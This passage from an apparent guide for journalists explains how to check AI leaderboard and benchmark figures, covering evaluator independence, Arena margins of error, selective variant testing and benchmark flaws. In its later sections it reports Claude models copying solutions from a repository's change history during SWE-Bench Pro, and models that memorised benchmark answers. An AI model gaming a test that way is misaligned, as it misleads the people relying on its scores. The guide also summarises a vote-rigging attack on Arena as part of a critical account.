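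The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the nonprofit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs, has tried to write down what independence requires. It published a standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, followed in September. It concerns evaluators who work inside AI companies, and asks for these conditions among others:

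- No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator, or has other significant business with it.
- No payment or reward depends on what the evaluator finds.
- The evaluator has full editorial control. The company can ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect such things as trade secrets, privacy and public safety.
- The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluator can count on its funding even then.

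Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a shorter definition: evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The letter's conditions are also a useful checklist for public leaderboards and benchmarks, though it wasn't written for them. Arena would have trouble meeting the ban on other business, since it sells analysis to developers it ranks. The FrontierMath contract would not have met the letter's call to limit confidentiality agreements.

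In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the Forum's AEF-1 checklist covers only whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. When METR assessed Anthropic this autumn, one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which Bak-Coleman cites, but a reader who saw only the checklist would have missed them. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

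Another gap concerns assessors with ties to competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations are stricter in a comparable case. They let an expert with ties to a company whose product competes with one under review join the discussion, but not vote on the affected recommendations.

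Bak-Coleman is right that the checklist is too narrow, and widening it takes a reporter very little effort. Reporters should ask whether an evaluator works for the developer now or has in the last four years, and also about job offers and any stake held by a rival.

Some reformers would change who pays for evaluations. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. A shared fund would make it harder for one company to punish its evaluator by taking its business elsewhere, but all the companies would still have an interest in lenient tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't get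 too comfortable with the company they assess.

### Governments, advocates and sceptics

Governments are hard to classify because their officials gain from different numbers. A narrow gap between American and Chinese models helps an American official who is asking for research money, while a wide one helps an official who is defending existing policy. Neither can do much about Arena's votes, but governments also run their own tests, sometimes jointly. For joint tests, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) suggests asking who defines the tasks and scoring, who controls the computers and access to models, and whether each participant can publish, repeat and continue the work. The paper found that Kenya's access came through a joint exercise on AI agents, and found no public record of how long that access would last or whether Kenya could renew it. A result credited to a group of governments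 may come from a test that only one or two of them could repeat.

Advocates and sceptics seldom make much money directly from a number, which can make them look neutral. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the Forum's members grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, part of which worries about human extinction. Page Hedley, for example, runs the standards organisation Guidelight, has advised OpenAI, directed an AI programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. These links to a developer, a funder and a source of forecasts are worth knowing about, but they don't show whether a given forecast was any good.

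The same test applies to Bak-Coleman, who calls predictions that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims" and whose case is stronger if evaluators look captured. Readers can judge that case themselves because the posts link to the documents they criticise.

### Newsrooms and prediction markets

In December 2025 CNN and CNBC made deals with Kalshi, a large prediction market. Its rival Polymarket has a deal with Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) found that who pays whom, and how much, remained largely undisclosed. Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket responded to the Review's questions.

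The markets want federal regulators to oversee them as financial exchanges, while many American states want to treat them as gambling businesses. According to CJR, a visible supply of contracts on politics, economics and culture helps the markets' argument, and news organisations provide the raw material as well as publicity. Sports make up 80% of trading on Kalshi, so a contract on which company will have the best AI model is useful to Kalshi even if hardly anyone trades it. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that the partnerships help audiences understand what may happen, which can also be true.

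Rupar and Legum (2026), in *How Kalshi infects the news* in the newsletter Public Notice, counted 58 CNBC articles since December that did little more than point to a Kalshi market. CNBC's standard disclosure mentions "customer acquisition and a minority investment", which means that CNBC earns money when a viewer becomes a Kalshi customer and gains if Kalshi becomes more valuable. Rupar and Legum found at least 22 cases in which CNBC wrote about Kalshi without the disclosure. One, on 16 June, was about traders' belief that Anthropic would quickly restore access to a model, and another, on 26 June, was about the timing of OpenAI's stock market listing. CNBC did not immediately respond to their request for comment.

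The 22 aren't a subset of the 58, because they include ordinary news stories, such as one about regulators' proposed rules for prediction markets. Reporting the counts as "22 of 58 articles" would therefore be wrong.

CNN ran at least 115 segments of "The Odds", in which the network's chief data analyst, Harry Enten, presents Kalshi prices. In one, his co-host took a 43% chance that Donald Trump would acquire part of Greenland to mean that "a lot of people made bets". Kalshi does not publish how many people bet, so the presenters had no way to check the reason they gave viewers for trusting the price.

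A network with such a deal can also affect the number it reports. CNBC showed a Kalshi QR code beside the odds for a candidate in the California governor's race. Viewers who scan such a code can trade in the market they just heard about, and the price they help set may appear in a later segment. So far, discovery has mostly led to some bad press. A reporter at another outlet who wants to use such a price should get it from the market itself and mention any deal between the market and the outlet that publicized the price.

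### A motive does not make a number false

Every party in the table has a motive, so a reader who rejected numbers for that reason would have none left. OpenAI may have had something to gain by retiring SWE-bench Verified once its progress there had slowed, but other people can inspect the faults it described. A test that rejects a working solution because of a function's name is faulty whoever points it out. Public Notice publishes on Substack, which according to CJR also has a partnership with a prediction market company. That gives Rupar and Legum an awkward connection of their own, but their article links to eleven of the undisclosed pieces, so anyone can check those.

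Many false numbers have no motive behind them. Blockport gained nothing by mistaking GPT-4's Arena score for its lead. People also don't always err in the direction a suspicious reader would expect. Such a reader might think that METR's staff want to see steep curves, but Cotra, who works there, has made forecasts that turned out too low more than once.

Numbers and caveats that go against their publisher's interest deserve extra trust. Angelopoulos volunteered that Arena's $100 million is not recurring revenue in the usual sense. There is little reason to doubt him, since this makes the company look a little less valuable. METR's notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable also deserves extra trust, because it weakened METR's own best-known chart.

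Knowing who gains from a number suggests which error to look for. If an evaluator's report finds no problems, it helps to check the evaluator's contract, and for a market price, it helps to check how much money is behind it. If a developer announces a high arena rating, the most likely problem is that it tried several versions of the model and showed only the best, so it helps to find out how many it tried.

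## Checking an arena score

A developer that announces first place on the arena seldom mentions how far ahead its model is or how many people voted. Arena publishes both figures, and readers can use them to work out, with simple arithmetic, whether the lead could be luck. It is harder to find out whether customers get the same model that won the votes, and whether the developer tried dozens of versions first.

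### How votes become a rating

Arena uses a method that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Unlike a plain count of wins, the method doesn't favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents.

1. Give each model an unknown strength, a positive number π. The chance that model A beats model B is π_A / (π_A + π_B).
2. Find the strengths that make the actual votes most probable, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. A win over a strong model then counts for more than a win over a weak one, and shared opponents link two models that never met.
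3. Convert each strength into points: rating = 400 × log10(π) + a constant. The constant only fixes where the scale starts.

If A leads B by d points, then π_B / π_A is 10^(−d/400), so A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The US-China comparison uses this formula. A 10-point lead means winning about 51% of votes, a 50-point lead 57%, and a 100-point lead 64%.

On 22 November, Arena (2026) had 427 models and 9.2 million votes in its main text ranking. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 more than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If those ratings were exact, Carbon would win about 51 of every 100 votes between the two.

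### The margin of error

The ratings are not exact, because different visitors would have voted differently. Suppose a model wins about half of its n votes. As in an opinion poll, the standard error of its win share, meaning the typical size of the chance error, is 0.5/√n. Near an even split the rating rises by about 695 points per unit of win share (that is, 4 × 400 / ln 10), or about 7 points for each percentage point. The standard error of the rating is therefore

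695 × 0.5/√n ≈ 347/√n.

The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points and the margin is about 12 points either way. The table compares the formula's margins with those Arena has published this autumn.

| Votes for the model | Margin from the formula | Arena's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 605 | ±28 | ±25 |
| 4,273 | ±10 | ±10 |
| 20,779 | ±5 | ±5 |
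| 84,375 | ±2 | ±3 |
| 194,909 | ±2 | ±3 |

The formula is good enough for a reporter who knows only the number of votes. Its margin is slightly too wide for models with few votes, because ties make the results less noisy, and too narrow for models with very many votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena has given extra weight to votes from rarer match-ups since July 2025, which widens the margins.

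If two models' scores have margins a and b, the combined margin for the gap between them is √(a² + b²). In mid-November the top two models had 1,526 ± 10 and 1,522 ± 5 points. The combined margin was about 11 points and the lead was 4, so the order could easily have been the reverse. Arena's "rank spread" column listed both models as anywhere from first to third. Two models 7 points apart would each need about 19,000 votes before the lead exceeded the combined margin.

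Readers can use the same arithmetic to check a lead published without a margin of error. Even if two models had only 1,000 votes each, Arena's minimum, the combined margin would be about 30 points, so the 39-point US lead in the AI Index was too large to be due to chance.

Ranks make small differences look large. In the mid-November table only 12 points separated the model in 20th place from the one in 40th.

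### Private tests and lucky winners

The margin is based on the assumption that a developer entered one model and published whatever score it got. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, challenged that assumption. It drew on two million votes and covered 243 models from 42 developers. The team disclosed that most of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the arena, and that the project began when one of those models seemed to be getting too few votes. Arena also had an interest in the outcome.

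Besides Meta's 27 private variants, Singh and colleagues found 10 from Google between January and March 2025, one from the small company Reka and none from academic labs. Counting variants on Arena's separate ranking for models that read images brought Meta's total to 43. They concluded that Arena had an unstated policy of letting a few favoured developers test many versions and publish only the best.

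LMArena answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as LMArena had room for. It said it had tested nine variants for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. That suggests the old wording was unclear, which may be why some smaller developers never tried.

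The two sides disagreed most about how much the practice raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that picks the best of many variants whose ratings follow a bell curve around 1,200. Their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary but about 50 points for 20 in the main text. In the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the gain depends entirely on how wide a bell curve the researchers chose. In Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes and used identical variants, the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each scored about 11 points too high.

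Arena's figure of 11 points is easy to check. The highest of 50 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. If the variants are identical, their scores differ only by sampling error, which has a standard error of 6.3 points, so the expected gain is 2.25 × 6.3, or about 14 points. Ties probably explain part of the difference from Arena's 11. For Meta's 27 variants the multiplier is about 2, which gives 13 points. Luck alone can therefore add ten to fifteen points, which is enough to decide most contests for first place but far less than 50 or 100.

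Testing 50 copies of one model doesn't show how much developers gain in practice, because the variants they test differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of Cohere's Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. That 38-point gap is a little more than chance would normally produce. Suppose the true scores of a developer's 50 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points. Noise raises the standard deviation of the measured scores to about 16 points, and the best variant will score about 37 above the average. By the discount formula for lucky winners, about 31 of those points are real and 5 or 6 are luck.

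Arena regards the real part of the gain from testing variants as a benefit, since a benchmark is meant to help people find the best model. The Decoder reported that Arena also welcomes testing if it helps developers adapt their models to the preferences of millions of people. That is a fair defence of the rating as a measure of what voters like, but a weaker defence of the ranking as a comparison between developers, because a company that tried 50 variants can finish above one that entered a single, equally good model.

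Arena also argues that the luck disappears as new votes arrive, since nobody selected the model based on those. This is right, but it takes time, and news stories about a launch use the score when it is most inflated. If Arena pools old and new votes, an 11-point bonus from the first 3,000 votes is still about 7 points after 2,000 new ones, and falls to 1 point only after about 30,000.

### Unequal shares of the votes

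Each vote also gives the developers of the two models a question that a real visitor asked. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of votes, while Reka's highest share was 3.3%.

LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the arena, and that its critics had arrived at 8.8% by leaving out models such as Llama and Gemma. Much of this dispute is about definitions. The paper separates 41 fully open-source models, with 8.9% of the data, from 83 others whose developers publish only the trained model, with 29.7%. Together they make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Neither side disputes that the largest developers get much more data than small ones.

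Such data is useful because visitors repeat questions. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were asked again word for word in January. In the training experiment that more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, most of the gain came from the first 30% of arena data in the mixture, which raised the win rate to 42.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the model's answers to 500 questions against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's MMLU score fell from 66.5% with no arena data to 65.9% with 70% arena data, so the model had not learned more facts from it.

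LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the arena. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with the arena's rankings. But a correlation across existing models can break down once somebody trains for the test, as Singh and colleagues argue about the arena itself. The experiment is good evidence that arena data helps a model answer arena-style questions, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many rating points that is worth.

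Ehud Reiter leaves out the result's conditions in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, where he writes that the process "can double Arena scores". The win rate on ArenaHard doubled, not the Arena score.

The critics also found that Arena had stopped collecting votes for 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's rating reflects the questions people asked before it was retired, and those questions change. The English share fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the whole order. LMArena promised to mark retired models and now keeps a public list of them.

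### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 shows how an accurate rating can still mislead. Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of its Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1,417 on the arena, which put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Maverick that people could download was a different model. Meta had disclosed the difference with the words "experimental chat version", but even Willison, an attentive software blogger, missed them at first. His *Initial impressions of Llama 4* reported that Maverick was in second place, and he added a correction after noticing the wording.

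Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's match-ups for people to inspect. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also added the downloadable version to the ranking. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that this version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reproduces a user's post that put it 32nd.

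One version of Maverick ranked 2nd in the arena, and the released version ranked 32nd within the same few days. A customer who chose Maverick for its 2nd-place rank would have received a model about 30 places lower. The released version's rank in November 2026, 260th, is of little use for judging the episode because hundreds of newer models have joined since.

### Style control and other settings

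Arena's style control setting adds terms for features such as answer length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula, estimates how much each one sways voters, and removes that effect from the ratings. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the experimental Maverick dropped from second to fifth with the setting on. The released version ranked about 30 places lower, so the adjustment seems to have corrected for only a small part of Meta's tuning.

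Style control matters a lot for other models. One Xiaomi model ranked 11th in Arena without style control in late October, and 31st in mid-November in the default ranking, which has style control on. An OpenAI model with about 43,000 votes went the other way, from 43rd without style control to 23rd with it. A few new models joined between those dates, but they can't explain moves of 20 places in opposite directions. As the French votes showed, the adjusted ranking is not automatically more accurate.

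Arena switched the setting off by default for its search ranking in August 2025, after noticing that style affected voters differently there. This May it began counting votes from some ordinary chats that it turns into contests. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had already been talking to, so it added corrections for both.

Leaving out ties also changes the scale. In Arena's ranking without ties, the mid-November leader had 1,550 ± 13 points instead of 1,526 ± 10. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same ranking with the same settings.

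### Rigged votes

A competitor could also cheat by voting. Arena hides the models' names, so a cheat must first work out which model wrote each answer. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) trained a program to do this, using each model's answers to 4,000 prompts. The training took a few hours on two graphics chips. The paper then simulated the attack with 25 models and about 23,000 real votes. Voting in every contest raised the favoured model's rank more than voting only when that model appeared, because its rank also depends on how its rivals do against each other.

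Arena's main ranking has some 400 times as many votes as the simulation, but the leading model's own vote count is what matters. When a model wins about half its votes, turning one loss into a win raises its rating by about 695/n points, where n is its number of votes. The mid-November leader had 4,273 votes and a 4-point lead, so turning about 25 of its wins into losses would have erased the lead. Other researchers who examined arena data in 2025 also found that dropping a very small share of the votes can change which model ranks first.

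A lead that 25 votes can erase is also well within the margin of error, so readers who ignore such leads won't be misled if somebody rigs them. Erasing a 39-point lead held by a model with 20,000 votes would require changing more than a thousand votes.

These simulations show that rigging is possible, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done it. Arena has since added defences. It discards votes from conversations in which the visitor tried to get a model to reveal its identity, which make up less than 4% of the total. Since September 2025 it has also removed the votes of users with statistically odd patterns. Outsiders can't tell how much rigging gets past these filters.

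### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules as they stood at the end of October 2026:

- Arena ranks only models that the general public can use worldwide, and lists each one after at least 1,000 votes, typically more. At 1,000 votes the margin is about 22 points either way.
- A developer may get a score shortly before release if it publicly commits to releasing the model within two weeks and confirms in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.
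- Developers may test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels, within the limits of Arena's system. Only the developer sees those results, and it can withdraw a variant at any time.
- If Arena tested a model anonymously before its release, it labels the score "preliminary" until enough new votes come in.

The identical-model requirement deals directly with the Maverick problem, at least for scores published before release. The rules have kept changing. The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let developers choose the standing instructions a public model received during testing, and the later version no longer mentions this.

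Arena did not adopt the two reforms that would have ended selective disclosure. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every variant's score permanently and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time. In its reply, LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived whenever a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel. The provisional label now covers every model that Arena tested anonymously, but the rules no longer specify a number of votes. A developer can still choose the best of many variants, and the public still can't see how many it tried.

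### Checks before quoting an arena score

1. Compare the lead with the combined margin of the two models. If the lead is smaller, describe the model as one of the leaders, not as the best.
2. Check that the ranked model is the one people can use. The full name on the leaderboard matters, including words such as "experimental", "preview" or "high". Arena ranks Claude Opus 4.6 twice, with 1,503 points at its high setting and 1,496 without it.
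3. Look at the number of votes and for the "preliminary" label. If the model is new, ask the developer how many variants it tested on the arena before the launch. A refusal to answer is worth reporting.
4. Find out which category the score comes from. On 22 November Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's ranking for software and IT questions by a single point. In a smaller category, Arena gave the leader a 19-point advantage on only 605 votes, which is still less than the combined margin of 28.
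5. Give the date, and the settings if they are not the default ones. In November 2024 a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and a newer Gemini was back on top on the 21st. The date matters even more to traders who have bet on which model will be first on a particular day.

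## Checking a benchmark score or a combined index

Launch announcements usually give benchmark scores as bare percentages. Each score depends on the version of the test, the software around the model and the tasks counted. Two careful testers who choose these differently can get different scores for the same model, so it helps to know first who chose them.

### Who ran the test

Evaluation Cards, a public collection of benchmark results, attributes every score to the organisation that reported it. Its guide for journalists describes a check that takes about three minutes:

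1. Find the model's page and open "Who reports what". It separates first-party results, which a developer reports for its own model, from third-party results, which come from someone else's test.
2. Read the "documented" badge. If it shows 14 out of 39, only 14 of the 39 details in the record are fully specified, and the scores need a caveat.
3. Look for a comparability warning, which flags scores on the "same" benchmark that used different questions, metrics or units.
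4. See which areas nobody tested. A blank means that nobody reported a result. It does not mean zero.
5. Quote the score with its tester and the date of the snapshot, because the figures change.

A reporter can do the same sorting by hand, for example with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Filters screened each question for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged questions. Testers who connected to the model directly got a refusal on those questions unless they switched on the same fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, compared how several testers handled this. One was Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks and ranks models, which also published its own account on launch day (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

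| Figure for Claude Fable 5 | Who reported it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions | Anthropic | First-party |
| Fallback in about 8% of test tasks | Artificial Analysis | Third-party, with access before launch |
| 22.0% on Agents' Last Exam, including Opus 4.8's work | The exam's evaluators | Third-party |
| Verified ARC-AGI score | Nobody | Not reported |

The first two figures are compatible because Anthropic counted sessions and Artificial Analysis counted test tasks. Most of the diverted tasks were science questions, which the filters often stop. ARC-AGI is a test of abstract reasoning with private questions. Its owner declined to run it because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days, so the blank in the last row doesn't reflect the model's ability.

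First-party results can be accurate. Epoch AI found that developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, matched independent runs. Labeling a score as first-party matters most when no independent score is available.

### The version and the harness

Benchmarks can change while keeping their names. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's description of how it runs that programming test, the group upgraded its software, test environments and limits on model output on 12 February 2026, and scores rose significantly. Anyone who compared a January score with a March one would credit the newer model with gains that came partly from the new set-up. For that reason, Epoch AI's default graph now leaves out the older results.

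The scoring rule can vary too. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 68.5% with partial credit, but Astra completed only 41.6% of workflows in full without breaking a rule. Both numbers are correct, but a company that wants to hand over whole jobs needs the second.

The harness is the set of prompts, tools and software around a model during a test. For simple question-and-answer tests, it is little more than the wording of the instructions. Epoch AI found that four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond each worded the instructions differently. When it varied the wording and the randomness setting for one OpenAI model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread no larger than chance could produce on 198 questions.

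The harness matters far more when the model works as an agent, because it determines which tools the agent has. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching harness changed the results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Many of the gaps promoted in launch announcements are smaller than that. If two developers each tested their own model in their own harness, a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models.

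Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and a leading product such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. A standard harness may suit one model better than another, and a harness tuned for each model may also be tuned to the test. An official choosing a tool for staff should look for a score measured with the product the staff will use.

### How many tasks, and which ones are missing

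Benchmark scores, like arena ratings, have a margin of error, because a test has only so many tasks. If a model passes a share p of n tasks, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 3.5 percentage points either way. Smaller tests have wider margins.

| Test | Tasks | Margin for a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|
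| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 3,000 | ±1.4 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | ±3.5 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | ±5.6 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) | 66 | ±9.7 points |
| CritPt, hard subset (science) | 40 | ±12.4 points |

The formula treats the tasks as a random sample of the kind of work the benchmark is meant to represent. It does not account for the additional error from faulty or leaked tasks.

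In September, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It ran each of the 66 tasks three times, which averages out luck on each task but adds no new tasks. Even if all 198 attempts counted as separate tasks, the margin of error would be 7 points for each score and about 10 for the gap between them. The true margin for the gap is somewhat smaller because the two models tend to fail the same tasks. Astra's 7-point lead is still weak evidence that it is better at this kind of work.

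Testers also drop tasks that won't run on their computers. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models, and Epoch AI uses 484. A reader can calculate how much the missing problems could change a score. A model that passes 80% of 477 problems has solved about 382. Its score on all 500 would be 76% if it failed the other 23 and 81% if it solved them.

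The real effect of omitting tasks is usually much smaller. When Epoch AI applied its own 16 omissions to a published score for GPT-5 Mini, the score fell from 59.9% to 59.8%. Missing tasks become a serious concern when the tester doesn't list them or can't explain why it left them out.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can be flawed even when it is run correctly. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 after an audit found faulty tests and contamination.

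Most of the faults were of two types. In 35.5% of the problems OpenAI audited, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description never mentioned. For example, one problem from a mathematics library described a single bug, but its tests covered three, so models often failed after fixing only the one described.

OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model had often failed. Engineers found 59.4% of these faulty, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. If a model could not solve any of the faulty ones fairly, the highest honest score would be around 84%, only about 3 points above the best published score at the time. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

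To look for contamination, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem and its solution, then had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to draw out details they could only have memorised. A second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and people reviewed the strongest cases. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a corrected line of code and its exact position in the file when given only the problem's identification code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The experiment shows that all three models had seen at least some of the answers in training, but not how many points this added to their scores.

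OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while software engineers counted 249 (34.1%). The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

That last figure is suspicious. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Some tests were too lax and accepted incomplete work, but the agents and the researcher put only 4.1% of the tasks in that category. The model must therefore have passed tasks that were broken in some other way, amounting to at least 3.6% of the total. By the engineers' count, that minimum is 5%. The model may have guessed what a hidden test required or known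 the answer.

OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting SWE-Bench Pro, since one of its agents had done badly on the version that Artificial Analysis used. But others had reached similar conclusions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes an audit of the full set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

### Copying the answer from the project's history

SWE-Bench Pro also had a flaw that let models find the answers during the test. Each task uses a copy of a real software project. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes an audit by the company Datacurve, which found that these copies contained the project's full change history, including the change that solved the task. An agent could look up that change and copy it. Datacurve caught Claude models doing this and labelled such passes "CHEATED".

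Datacurve makes DeepSWE, a competing test, so its finding needed confirmation. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the same weakness. The Center hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, where the original projects are kept, but warned that its fixes might be incomplete.

In mid-June, Artificial Analysis replaced a version of SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the index score of OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, then rose from 65 to 76, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. A buyer using the old ranking would have been choosing partly by which agent found the answers, though none of this shows that Anthropic meant its model to copy them.

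According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, whenever an agent passes a Terminal-Bench task, an AI judge now reads everything the agent did and zeroes the score if the agent copied a solution or tampered with the grading. An agent that looks for a solution online, finds none and then solves the task keeps its credit. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of attempts that it zeroed. If a leaderboard publishes no such figure, it is worth asking whether anyone read the agents' work.

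### How combined indexes are built

Since any one test can fail like this, several organisations combine many into a single number. The current Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis covers nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The index is a weighted average of the test scores, and each category counts for 25%. Some tests produce ratings, which Artificial Analysis first converts to percentages. For AA-Briefcase, which sets multi-week office projects, the formula is (rating − 500) / 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%.

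A combined score can hide how unevenly a model performs across areas. Raschka's gallery of score profiles lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, made up of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. If knowledge work counted for half and the other three shared the rest equally, the total would be about 31. The right weights depend on what the reader wants a model for.

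Changes to the Artificial Analysis index affected model rankings in September 2026. On 3 September, Willison (2026) quoted its first result for GPT-6 Astra, 61 points, level with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 behind Claude Fable 5.1. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) added two tests, dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had mastered it, and doubled the weight of private test material to 40%. It made two more changes within days. On 9 September, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported the two models level.

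Astra had made up 5 points in six days because the tests changed. It did well on the two tests added most recently, while Fable 5.1 was stronger on some of the others. The new tests were also harder, and Fable 5.1's score fell from 66 to 53. A chart that joined those two scores would make Fable 5.1 look much worse after a week.

Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes. Private tests are harder to game, and it says it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several big launches. But a lead that disappears when two tests change is not a strong basis for calling one model the most capable. Before quoting a rank, a reporter should check whether the same model leads in the individual categories and note the index's version number. The Coding Agent Index, for example, has had eight versions since May.

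Artificial Analysis also has investors, as test makers usually do. One is Andrew Ng, whose company DeepLearning.AI published *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The article discloses his investment.

#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds its index without choosing weights. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that Google DeepMind funded and two of its researchers co-wrote. It puts models and benchmarks on one scale and assumes that

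expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the values that best fit the known results, in this case 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that overlap with both, much as shared opponents link models on the arena.

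Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at 2.65 and OpenAI's older o3 at 2.51. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2, the formula predicts scores of 79% and 73%. On a test the size of GPQA Diamond, that difference would be within the margin of error. Combining many tests is useful mainly because it can detect differences that a single small test misses.

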